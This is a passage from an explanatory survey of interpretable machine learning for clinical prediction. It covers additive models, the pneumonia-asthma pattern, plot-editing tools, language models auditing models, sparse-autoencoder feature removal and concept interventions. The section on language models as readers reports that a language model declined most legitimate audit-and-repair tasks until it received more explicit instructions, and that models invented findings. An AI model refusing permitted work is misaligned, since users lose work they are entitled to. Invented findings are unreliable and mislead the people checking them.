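| Stored cases | Possible, by looking for differences from the old cases | Hard, because the measure of similarity is opaque | Possible, if the user can open the old records |

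The last entry could have helped in the pneumonia case. A point score that subtracted one point for asthma would look wrong to any doctor, but it would not reveal the cause. A doctor who opened the records of similar past patients might find that the asthmatics had survived in intensive care. Seeing the evidence could also help with images. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable", which identifies the type of X-ray machine. If a network with stored parts did the same, it would probably display a patch of lettering as its evidence.

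### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Wu and colleagues tried to keep the accuracy of a neural network while making it easier to follow. Their method, tree regularization, penalises a network during training if it takes a large decision tree to imitate it:

1. Run the network on the training cases and record its yes-or-no answers.
2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those answers, right or wrong.
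3. Count how many questions the tree asks per case, on average. Call this $\Omega(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce $\sum_n \text{loss}(y_n,\hat y_n) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$, and repeat.

Training nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the total, but the last step leaves no slope to follow, because a tiny nudge usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. The researchers therefore train a second, small network to estimate $\Omega$ smoothly from the weights, and update it during training.

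One small tree may be too crude for a whole hospital. In the regional version, experts first divide the cases into groups, for example by type of intensive care unit, and each group $r$ gets its own tree. The penalty is the size of the largest one:

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(\theta) = \max_r \Omega_r(\theta).$$

Penalising the sum instead could lead training to reduce the number of questions by giving everyone in some group the same answer. On artificial data with five regions, a network with the regional penalty classified 93% of test points correctly, compared with 85% with a single tree and 83% with no penalty.

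The method also did well on medical records. Its networks predicted the outcomes of HIV treatment with AUCs 0.03 to 0.15 higher than those of networks with standard penalties, when the imitation trees used 10 to 15 questions per case. A doctor could work through that many questions, but not quickly.

The trees did help clinicians spot odd patterns. A sepsis specialist thought it sensible that one tree used measures of breathing to predict who would need a ventilator. But another tree gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death, and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data, which is the kind of suspicion the asthma rule should raise. These results are encouraging, but they come from the comments of very few doctors, and nobody measured whether the doctors' predictions improved.

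The network still makes the predictions, and the tree only imitates it. The two agreed on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task, and agreed least often when predicting death in hospital. Wu and colleagues welcome some disagreement because it lets the network handle hard cases that a small tree would get wrong. But those may well be the cases where a doctor most wants to check the reasoning.

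A hospital could run both the network and the tree and warn the doctor whenever they disagree. Even when they agree, the network may have reached the answer through different steps, so the tree is still a post-hoc explanation, though the network was trained to be easier to explain. If the hospital used the tree itself to make predictions, doctors could check every step, but the predictions would probably be less accurate.

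### Adding what the database lacks

Rudin argues for visible calculations partly because people may need to consider facts that no database holds. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know this, and argues that they would see it at once if the model were transparent. That is true, but a published list of inputs would also show them what is missing.

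Rudin also argues that when a model is a black box, it is hard to work out how far an extra fact should move the estimated risk. The arithmetic itself is simple:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{fact}\mid \text{seizure, same inputs})}{P(\text{fact}\mid \text{no seizure, same inputs})}.$$

Suppose that, among patients with the same EEG findings and history, some fact is twice as common in those who go on to have seizures as in those who don't. If it is true of the patient with two points, the odds of a seizure double from 0.37 to 0.74, and the risk rises from 27% to 42%.

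This calculation needs only the predicted risk, so it would work equally well with a black box. But the ratio has to be for patients with the same inputs, which is harder to estimate. A doctor may know that a fact is twice as common among seizure patients in general, but the model's inputs may already account for part of that link. If the ratio among patients with the same inputs is only 1.2, the risk should rise to 31%, not 42%. A doctor who can see the model's six items can check whether any of them already covers the new fact, but a judge can hardly do this for a model with 130 inputs and a secret formula. Rudin's argument is strongest here, although the doctor still has to estimate the ratio even when the model is fully visible.

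A short calculation also makes it easier to catch wrong inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A doctor can check six items against the patient in a minute or two.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so a hospital may not have to give up accuracy to use a formula its doctors can read. The usual objection is that complex models predict better, but in 2018 Rudin had yet to find a high-stakes task that needed a black box. In a contest that year on predicting loan defaults, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

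Rudin adds that interpreting a model can help people improve their data. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the models and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) provides recent support. It compares ten models that used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. But two of the inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, could be consequences of the heart attack. Without them, the AUCs fell to between 0.840 and 0.844, with the additive model at 0.843. Removing the two inputs changed the AUC about ten times as much as switching models did, and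 a doctor could have questioned both after reading the list of inputs.

A survey made up largely of simple questions may contain few patterns that only a complex model can find, and readable models do worse in wider comparisons. The TabArena benchmark ranks models on 51 datasets in table form, using Elo ratings as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. In *TabArena* (2025), the best version of an additive model was rated 1,292 and the top neural network 1,569, so the additive model should beat the network about one time in six. Linear models reached only 919.

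An Elo rating counts narrow and wide wins alike, so it exaggerates small differences. The benchmark's other measure is more useful for a hospital. It averages, across datasets, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given model's. For the additive model this was 14.4%, so if the best method had an AUC of 0.90, the additive model's would be about 0.883. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a gap of the same size, with an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model.

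The gap has probably grown since 2025 because of tabular foundation models, large networks that can make predictions from a new table without being retrained on it. In *TabArena*, the best method had on average 7.8% less error than a tuned CatBoost, a black box that adds up many small trees. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published 15 months later, the figure was 16.3%. By November 2026, another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, had taken the lead, according to *TabAbax* (2026).

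Rudin's claim that the trade-off is not inevitable still holds, since the heart attack study found almost no trade-off. The broader claim that algorithms tend to perform similarly on tables with meaningful inputs looks weaker than it did in 2018.

Contrary to Rudin, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* recommends a black box with explanations, because predictions built from the explanations alone were nearly as accurate as the black box's. But if so, a hospital could use those simpler predictions directly, and its doctors would be reading the model that made them.

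Averages over 51 datasets are weak evidence about any one hospital's patients. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task, which would show any difference in accuracy on that task. Struck and colleagues did something close to this for the seizure score. A regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights had an AUC of 0.837, against 0.819 for the six-item score. They chose the six items so that doctors could use the score quickly.

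The comparison should include several kinds of readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Additive models and short formulas found by computer search usually did best at predicting numbers, but no method was reliably ahead at predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

### Why many models fit equally well

Rudin also offers a reason to expect that an accurate, readable model often exists. For any dataset, consider all the models whose error $L$ is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best model's:

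$$\{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Statisticians call the set of models that predict about equally well on a dataset the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Because data are limited and noisy, this set is often large, and a large, varied set probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, so it may not hold for every one.

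Correlated inputs are one reason the set is large. Suppose two blood tests almost always rise together. One point score gives two points for a high result on the first test, another gives two points for a high result on the second, and a third gives one point for each. All three give the same total when both tests are high or both are normal. They differ only for the rare patient with one high result, who gets two points, none or one. The data contain too few such patients to show which score is right, but a doctor who knows that the first test often gives false alarms has good reason to prefer the score that uses only the second.

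*FasterRisk* (2022) makes this kind of choice practical. Its algorithm first finds a good model with few items and unrounded weights, then swaps items to collect many others that fit almost as well, and then scales and rounds the weights into whole points. A doctor can then choose from a pool of scores with about the same accuracy.

The doctor shouldn't choose a score on measured accuracy alone, because the most accurate one may rank first because of a false pattern like the one for asthma. A reader who sees only one score from the pool, with no points for the second blood test, may also wrongly conclude that the test is medically irrelevant, when the algorithm could just as well have left out the first test instead.

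## Finding and repairing wrong patterns before the model is used

A readable model can fit the records well and still contain a false or dangerous pattern. Before anyone relies on it, people can compare each of its parts with what they know and change the ones that look wrong. The best-known example is the additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 to data on the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1990s project.

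### Reading the pneumonia plots

The model used 46 inputs, from age and medical history to blood tests and X-ray findings. Each input had its own plot, and the training program added heat maps for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. This readable model was no less accurate on the test patients than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a black box that averages many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

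Each plot shows how many points an input adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of death. The model adds the points from all 56 plots to a baseline that corresponds to the average risk of 11%. For example, the age plot gives 0.20 points at age 82, so an 82-year-old patient who gets zero points from every other plot has a 13% risk of death.

The asthma plot showed that the model lowered the predicted risk for asthmatics, as the old rule had. Other plots showed the same reduction for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also get care earlier and more aggressively. They wanted someone to investigate before anyone removed or changed either of those two plots.

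Other plots showed how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart rate plot was high for very slow and very fast hearts, and the model treated all rates from 40 to 120 alike. The researchers found that the records contained no patients in that range. Instead, 91% of patients had a zero, which the database used for both normal and missing results. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the plot that wasn't based on any patients. Converting normal rates to zero first would solve the problem, but only if someone had noticed it.

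Most patients also had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The model predicted a lower risk for them, probably because a zero meant the test hadn't been done, and doctors tend not to order it for patients who look healthy. This pattern is useful, but it would no longer hold if the hospital began testing everyone.

The plots are jagged, which helps people find such problems. When the researchers fitted smooth curves instead, they lost details such as small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, and accuracy fell close to that of logistic regression. The jump at 67 might reflect changes in insurance and activity after retirement. The one at 86 might be an accident of the data, or doctors might treat patients over 85 differently.

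People cannot read every plot when a model has thousands. The same researchers built a second model, with 4,456 terms, that used 3,956 inputs to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they examined the six terms that raised the patient's risk the most. This helps a doctor understand a patient, but it could easily miss a dangerous pattern that affects other patients.

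### Deleting or redrawing a term

A person can repair the asthma plot by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma adds points, much as the 1990s team could repair its regression weight. Every plot averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged.

Deleting the plot from the finished model can give a different result from removing the input and training the model again, because retraining can let other inputs take over the deleted effect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and that 80 of those 100 and 80 of the other 900 wheeze. In the records, 5% of the patients with asthma and 11% of the others died, whether or not they wheezed. A model trained with both inputs gives points for asthma and none for wheezing, so deleting its asthma plot gives everyone the average risk of 10.4%.

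If the team instead retrains the model without asthma, wheezing becomes a stand-in for it. Half of the 160 patients who wheeze are asthmatics, and the recorded death rate for the whole group is 8%. The new model therefore gives an asthmatic who wheezes a risk of 8%, which is still too low. It also gives 8% to the 80 patients who wheeze for other reasons, whose risk the old model correctly put at 11%. Retraining has spread the error to these patients and made it harder to spot, because a slightly protective effect looks less absurd for wheezing than for asthma.

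Editing the finished model avoids this, but real inputs overlap, so other plots may have absorbed part of the asthma effect from the start. This could partly explain the low scores for chronic lung disease. A team that deletes a suspect plot should therefore check the edited model's predictions for real patients with asthma.

A plot can look wrong even when the term it shows makes the model more accurate. Suppose a laboratory has two machines and one reads 2 points too high. The best model subtracts 2 points for patients whose blood went through that machine. A doctor reading the plots would see that one machine seems to protect patients, and might delete the term. The model would then rate everyone tested on that machine as sicker than they are. Statisticians call an input like the choice of machine a suppressor. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of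 additive models*, warn that both linear and additive models can make suppressors look important even though they carry no information about the outcome.

Engineers edit models in similar ways. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) modifies an additive model's curves after training to match the known physics of how ground slides sideways in an earthquake. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the most accurate model first, then removing or adding terms on expert advice, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

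### Why a test set cannot judge the repair

It is misleading to judge the asthma repair by whether the edited model predicts better on patients it has not seen, because the test data contain the same distortion as the training data.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die when hospitals send them to intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. A common score for a predicted risk $p$ is the log loss, where lower is better. In a group with a death rate of $q$, it averages

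$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. In the test data $q$ is 5%, so the unrepaired prediction of 5% gets the best possible score, 0.199. Deleting the asthma plot might move the prediction to 11%, which scores 0.221. Redrawing it at 20%, the true risk at home, scores 0.292. The closer the repair comes to the truth about home treatment, the worse it does on the test.

The unrepaired pattern isn't wrong for every purpose. A life insurer wants to know how many asthmatics with pneumonia will die under the care they usually get. For that, 5% is the right figure, and "correcting" it would make the insurer's forecasts worse. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs a different quantity:

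$$P(\text{death}\mid x)\ \text{ for the insurer,}\qquad P(\text{death}\mid x,\ do(\text{home}))\ \text{ for the doctor.}$$

Here $x$ stands for the patient's inputs, and $do(\text{home})$ means that the hospital sends the patient home regardless of what it would normally do. The records contain plenty of evidence about the insurer's quantity but almost none about the doctor's. So people need to know what decision the model will inform before they can tell whether a pattern needs repair.

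A test set can still show that an edit has made predictions worse for patients whom the distortion doesn't affect. To find out whether the repair itself is right, a team needs other evidence, such as outcomes from hospitals that treated asthmatics differently, or the results of using the edited model.

### GAM Changer and its users

Changing a plot used to require writing code, which few doctors can do. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit an additive model's plots with a mouse. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, flatten it to the height of its left or right edge, or set it to zero.

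Another tool makes a stretch of curve rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. For a rising curve with original heights $f_b$ and $n_b$ patients in each interval $b$, it finds new heights $g_b$ that minimise

$$\sum_b n_b\,(g_b-f_b)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_1\le g_2\le g_3\le\dots$$

If neighbouring intervals with 100 and 300 patients have heights of 0.5 and 0.3, the tool sets both to 0.35, their weighted average.

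After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy on up to several thousand patients. The user can see the figures for everyone, for the patients in the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women. A separate panel shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. The program saves every edit with the time and a note where the user can give reasons. Users can undo edits, and must confirm each one before saving the model.

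Two physicians on the team tried it on real models. One model used the records of 26,564 children to predict which of them doctors would treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. One physician suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, so treatment came too late to appear in the data. The team flattened the dip and smoothed several others. The physician thought that removing unpredictable behavior from a model made it much safer.

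The physician also left alone a jump in predicted risk at extremely high blood pressures. Those readings were probably typing errors, but in a sepsis model a false alarm does less harm than a missed case. For breathing rate, the physician kept a plateau in risk at moderately fast rates instead of replacing the curve with a straight line, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without having sepsis.

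With the pneumonia model, the team set the effect of asthma to zero, which they call a conservative edit because the true effect may well be positive. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to the level of people about 30 years younger. That edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients on display, mostly women, since women live longer. It turned two correct predictions into false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The team also smoothed out the jump in risk at age 86. They did not establish whether the jump came from chance or from how doctors treated very old patients, so this edit rests on the belief that risk should rise gradually.

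These examples show that doctors can find and change patterns they distrust, but not that the edited models are better at guiding treatment. Wang and colleagues therefore regard accuracy on existing data as a secondary measure, and planned to follow the sepsis model's performance in a large hospital.

Seven data scientists also tried the program, on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. They gave it the highest possible score for enjoyment and 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use. All seven already built additive models at work and had volunteered through the message board of the software that GAM Changer belongs to, so they were probably inclined to rate it well. The scores don't measure whether their edits were correct.

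Their disagreements are more informative. The loan model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little, and the researchers suggested raising the lower scores. Five of the seven thought the pattern made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of these five raised the scores anyway. One argued that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, already covered inexperience. The other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third refused to make the change without asking a finance expert, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed it.

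All the participants could read the curve, but they disagreed about what it meant and what the model was for. Of the two who raised the scores, one was making a claim about the data and the other was applying a principle of fairness, which may be a good reason but has nothing to do with who repays. If people record their reasons, an auditor can tell which kind of reason was behind each change. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they liked, and another thought it more "objective" to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. But someone who retrains until the result looks right is also imposing an opinion, and leaves less of a record of it.

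The plots are hard to read correctly, even for data scientists. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used the plots of additive models or SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The researchers interviewed 11 as they used the tools and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Doctors with less training in statistics are unlikely to do better without help, and a person who misreads a plot may change a pattern that was correct.

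Beginners tend to focus too much on which values in a plot lie above zero and too little on the plot's shape. The position of the zero line is only a convention, so a plot that runs from −0.2 to 0.2 describes the same differences between patients as one that runs from 0 to 0.4.

### Rules imposed during training

Instead of correcting a curve afterwards, a team can give the training program rules to follow. A common rule is that a curve must never fall:

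$$f_j(a)\le f_j(b)\quad\text{whenever } a<b.$$

The program then rejects any change to the curve that would break the rule. Asthma, for example, is either absent or present, so under the rule it can add points but never subtract them.

Such a rule prevents the most embarrassing errors, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Because asthma is associated with lower risk in the records, the program will set its effect to zero, the lowest value the rule allows. It can still attach the lower risk to other inputs, such as wheezing or lung disease, just as it can after retraining without asthma. For asthma to add the right number of points, someone must specify that number.

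Rules can also remove real information. The doctors in the 1990s project divided each continuous input into ranges that made medical sense, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. But one of the seven data scientists reported that smoothing out bumps and forcing curves to rise or fall steadily had made models more accurate once they were in use. A sensible rule can improve predictions when the bumps are noise. However, testing on data with the same distortion as the training data won't reveal the benefit of a rule or an edit.

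### Language models as readers

A language model can review hundreds of plots without fatigue and can draw on some medical knowledge. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, used GPT-4 to review an additive model of the pneumonia data. They converted each plot into a list of intervals and values. Because the whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, it described one plot at a time, noted anything abnormal, and then combined its notes into a ranked list.

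Some of its findings were good. It found that the records contained impossible negative levels of albumin, a blood protein. It also found that predicted risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, and suggested that such patients might be rare or might get more aggressive treatment. The explanation about treatment uses the same kind of reasoning that exposed the asthma rule.

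GPT-4's list of the six most surprising inputs also had weaknesses. It left out asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease. It included blood pressure because high pressure is usually dangerous but here went with lower risk. But doctors know that very low blood pressure is a danger sign in hospital patients, so they would expect part of that pattern. The published examples describe surprises and possible causes, but do not show a model being edited to repair a pattern.

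In another example, GPT-4 calculated that an 82-year-old had a 57.2% chance of dying, when the risk was about 14%. It correctly read 0.29 from the age plot and converted that from log-odds to a probability, but it left out the baseline. Lengerich and colleagues marked the answer as correct even though they had built the tool themselves, which suggests that a fluent explanation can make people less careful.

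The older GPT-3.5 failed more seriously. When the researchers asked it for surprises in a model without supplying the model, it invented five, including effects of smoking and winter, although the pneumonia data include neither smoking nor season. GPT-4 recognised that the model was missing.

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models read plots. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 plots, while GPT-3.5 got 3 and 9 right. To check that GPT-4 was reading the plot and not reciting from memory, the team swapped the values for men and women in a model of who survived the Titanic. GPT-4 described the swapped plot correctly and called the result counterintuitive. Posit, a data analysis software company, reports in its *AI Newsletter* (2026) that language models still often misdescribed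 plots with counterintuitive trends in 2025, but had become much better by June 2026.

The most thorough test so far comes from Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026). They trained eight models on the records of a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted fault: it underestimated the risk of some group, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an arbitrary jump. A reversed risk factor closely resembles the asthma pattern. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could audit the models only by submitting imaginary patients and receiving predictions.

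GPT-6 Astra found the fault in 23 of the 24 copies, in all three attempts at each, and almost always listed it first. It missed only the smallest reversal. A program by Liu and Yang found all 24 faults, but they had designed it for these three kinds of fault and given it a list of known risk factors. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, but it had to supply the medical knowledge itself.

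GPT-6 Astra also flagged many other possible faults. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features that were too small or too local to count, but 15% of all the checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. It made the most reports on additive models, about 22 per attempt, because their curves consist of small steps and it reported many of these steps as faults. A person would have to sort through the reports to find the ones that matter.

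GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models. Only 11% held in patients from later in the trial, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Checking against later patients is a good way to discard noise, but it would not have caught the asthma pattern, because later patients would show it too. It would be sensible for a language model to propose problems, a program to confirm that each one is in the inspectable model, and a doctor to work out where it came from.

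These results weaken one argument for inspectable models, the 1990s team's worry that a network nobody could read might have unsuspected faults. A team today could find many such faults by querying the network. Repairing them would still be harder in a neural network than in an additive model, where the team can change the asthma plot directly.

Some researchers have nevertheless asked language models to repair networks. In separate experiments, Liu and Yang (2026, *Computation, not weight access*) simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a small network on records that were missing many deaths of women farmers over 65. The network therefore estimated these women's odds of dying at about a fifth of what they should have been. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it found the affected group in all six attempts.

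Repair was harder. Given a one-sentence general instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. One of its objections was that a network whose output changes smoothly with age cannot be changed only for patients over 65. That is correct, though an approximate repair may be good enough. With more explicit instructions, the model attempted every task. The best repair by a language model was no better than one by an ordinary program. The researchers could compare the results with a network trained on correct records, a comparison a real hospital could not make.

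### Networks that are readable only in part

Some networks offer a person something to edit. In a concept bottleneck model, the second stage often gives each named concept a weight:

$$\hat y = w_0+\sum_k w_k\,\hat c_k.$$

If a chest X-ray model has learned to rely on a concept such as "lettering in the corner", a person can prune that concept by setting its weight to zero, so that it no longer directly affects any prediction. Pruning changes the model for all future cases, whereas correcting a concept's value changes one patient's prediction. But pruning would not remove any influence that the lettering has on the model's estimates of other concepts, such as "enlarged heart".

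Most networks have no named concepts at all. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, propose a procedure called SHIFT that first looks for some. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's internal activity $x$ into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that often corresponds to something a person can recognise, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.

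SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature $a$ affects the classifier's performance $m$. Setting the feature to zero changes $m$ by roughly $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$, so the program can estimate the effects of many features together without switching each one off.
2. Have a person look at texts that activate each of the influential features, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
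3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If accuracy suffers, retrain the last layer of the classifier on the original data.

The researchers tested it on short biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so those data could not show whether the classifier had learned about jobs or gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They judged that 55 of 67 influential features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B, both small language models, were irrelevant, mostly because they responded to gender.

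The table's gender columns show how often the answers would be right if "professor" meant a man and "nurse" a woman, so 50% means gender has no influence. The worst group is the one of the four job and gender combinations that the classifier gets wrong most often.

| Method | Pythia: job correct | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: job correct | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
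| Original classifier | 62% | 87% | 24% | 68% | 82% | 18% |
| Random features removed | 62% | 88% | 24% | 67% | 82% | 18% |
| Classifier using named concepts | 83% | 60% | 68% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| SHIFT | 89% | 54% | 76% | 76% | 52% | 50% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93% | 52% | 89% | 95% | 52% | 93% |
| Training on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 92% | 95% | 51% | 93% |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it used no labelled examples of male nurses. Removing the same number of random features had no effect, so the result depended on which features the person chose. In Gemma, removing 43 of the 46 features also made the classifier worse at identifying jobs, and a simpler method based on named concepts did better until retraining reversed that loss.

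Retraining could have made the model rely on gender again, since the training data still linked it perfectly to the job. It didn't, which suggests that the remaining features carried little usable information about gender. This result is more encouraging than the wheezing example, where a related input took over after retraining. But the researchers removed dozens of related features together, while a doctor who deletes only asthma leaves all the related inputs in place.

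The test also favoured SHIFT, because gender is easy to recognise in a biography and the researchers judged the features themselves. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates SHIFT with a very similar case, a classifier that uses pronouns to tell doctors from nurses. Medical patterns would be harder to repair. Asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia, so a person following the second step would probably keep it. Removing it would not be enough either, because SHIFT can only set a feature to zero, and asthma should raise the predicted risk.

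The larger uncertainty is in $\varepsilon(x)$, the part of the network's activity that the autoencoder cannot break into features. In a separate test of grammar, removing it from the main channel that carries information between the network's layers sharply reduced performance. SHIFT leaves it in place, so an unwanted influence could survive there unnoticed. For the biographies, the researchers could rule out a large effect because they could test on biographies of male nurses and female professors. To do the same check, a hospital in the position of the pneumonia team would need records of asthmatics whom doctors had sent home, and it has hardly any.

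## Correcting the model's steps in a single case

Redrawing a curve or deleting a term changes a model's answers in every case, but often the general pattern is fine and the model has only misread one patient or photograph. A concept bottleneck model estimates named concepts and computes its answer from them, so a person can correct the misread concept and have the model recompute its answer. Researchers call this an intervention.

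### One correction, worked through

In this example, a model classifies the bird in a photograph as a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow. It gives each concept a value from −1 (clearly absent) to +1 (clearly present), multiplies each value by a weight, and adds the results to get a score $s$. The probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The numbers are invented, but a model in one of the experiments below works the same way.

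| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Adds to score | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | +1.50 |
| White throat | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.5 | +0.2 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Score | | | −0.85 | +1.40 |
| Probability of Savannah | | | 30% | 80% |

The model has missed the stripes on the bird's chest, so it answers "Le Conte's". A user who can see the stripes clicks on "striped chest", which sets the value to +1. The score rises by the weight times the change in the value,

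$$w_k\,(c_k^{\text{new}}-c_k^{\text{old}}) = 1.5\times(1-(-0.5)) = 2.25,$$

and the answer changes to "Savannah". The user had to know what stripes look like, but nothing about sparrows. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, expected interventions to be particularly useful in tasks like this, where people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer. The concept doesn't have to cause the answer. Swelling might predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting a misread swelling could still improve the model's grade.

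A person correcting the model's steps cannot add a fact for which the model has no concept. A birdwatcher may know that only one of the two species has ever turned up at the lake in the photograph, but cannot enter this because none of the model's concepts covers it. Meehl's broken leg is the same kind of fact. The person can still reject the model's answer, but has to judge without the model's help how much the fact matters.

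*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) measured how a missing concept affects accuracy, using pictures of fictional robots. A rule known to the researchers assigns each robot to one of two types based on features such as foot shape. In one test, the model had concepts for only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Even after a computer had corrected every concept, the model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. A model with all the right concepts correctly classified 91% of the first group and 93% of the second.

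Correcting a step also doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose the pneumonia model from the 1990s had used chest scans to estimate whether patients had asthma, and had missed it in one patient. If a doctor correctly changed "absent" to "present", the predicted risk of death would fall, because the weights would still link asthma to lower risk.

Repairing a weight can make corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues tried a repair that a sensible person might make, forbidding the model to count knees as evidence against one type of robot. The model could barely detect knees, so ignoring them made it more accurate before any corrections. But knees did matter, and they were the concept that most often needed correcting. After the repair, correcting every concept raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight before.

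### Corrections made by a computer

Most of the evidence for interventions comes from experiments that simulate the human expert. Koh and colleagues tested their models on 36,369 knee X-rays, graded for arthritis on a four-step scale, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In place of an expert, a program replaced the model's estimate of a concept with the true value from the dataset. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

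This procedure assumes that the expert notices which concepts to check, never misreads one, and always enters the correction. Koh and colleagues call their bird results "still optimistic" because an expert can misread a concept, and because they gave every bird of a species the same concept values. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded every crow as having them.

Species-level values make corrections look better than they are, because they partly reveal the answer. A later model for telling the two sparrows apart used six concepts, chosen because their values differ between the species. It identified all 59 test photographs correctly when its developers supplied the dataset's values, and 81% of them when it used its own readings. An expert looking at a bird from behind could not supply the colour of its chest, but Koh and colleagues avoided that particular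 problem by correcting only the parts visible in each photograph.

The X-ray test is more realistic because the concept values mostly came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues took their results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take more careful studies with people. Radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade, so a person who supplies all ten has already done much of the work of grading.

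Researchers still use simulated corrections. For example, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) rely on them in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* to argue that their training method makes interventions more reliable. Such tests can show that a model responds properly to true values, but not that a person would supply those values.

### Clinicians and blackjack players

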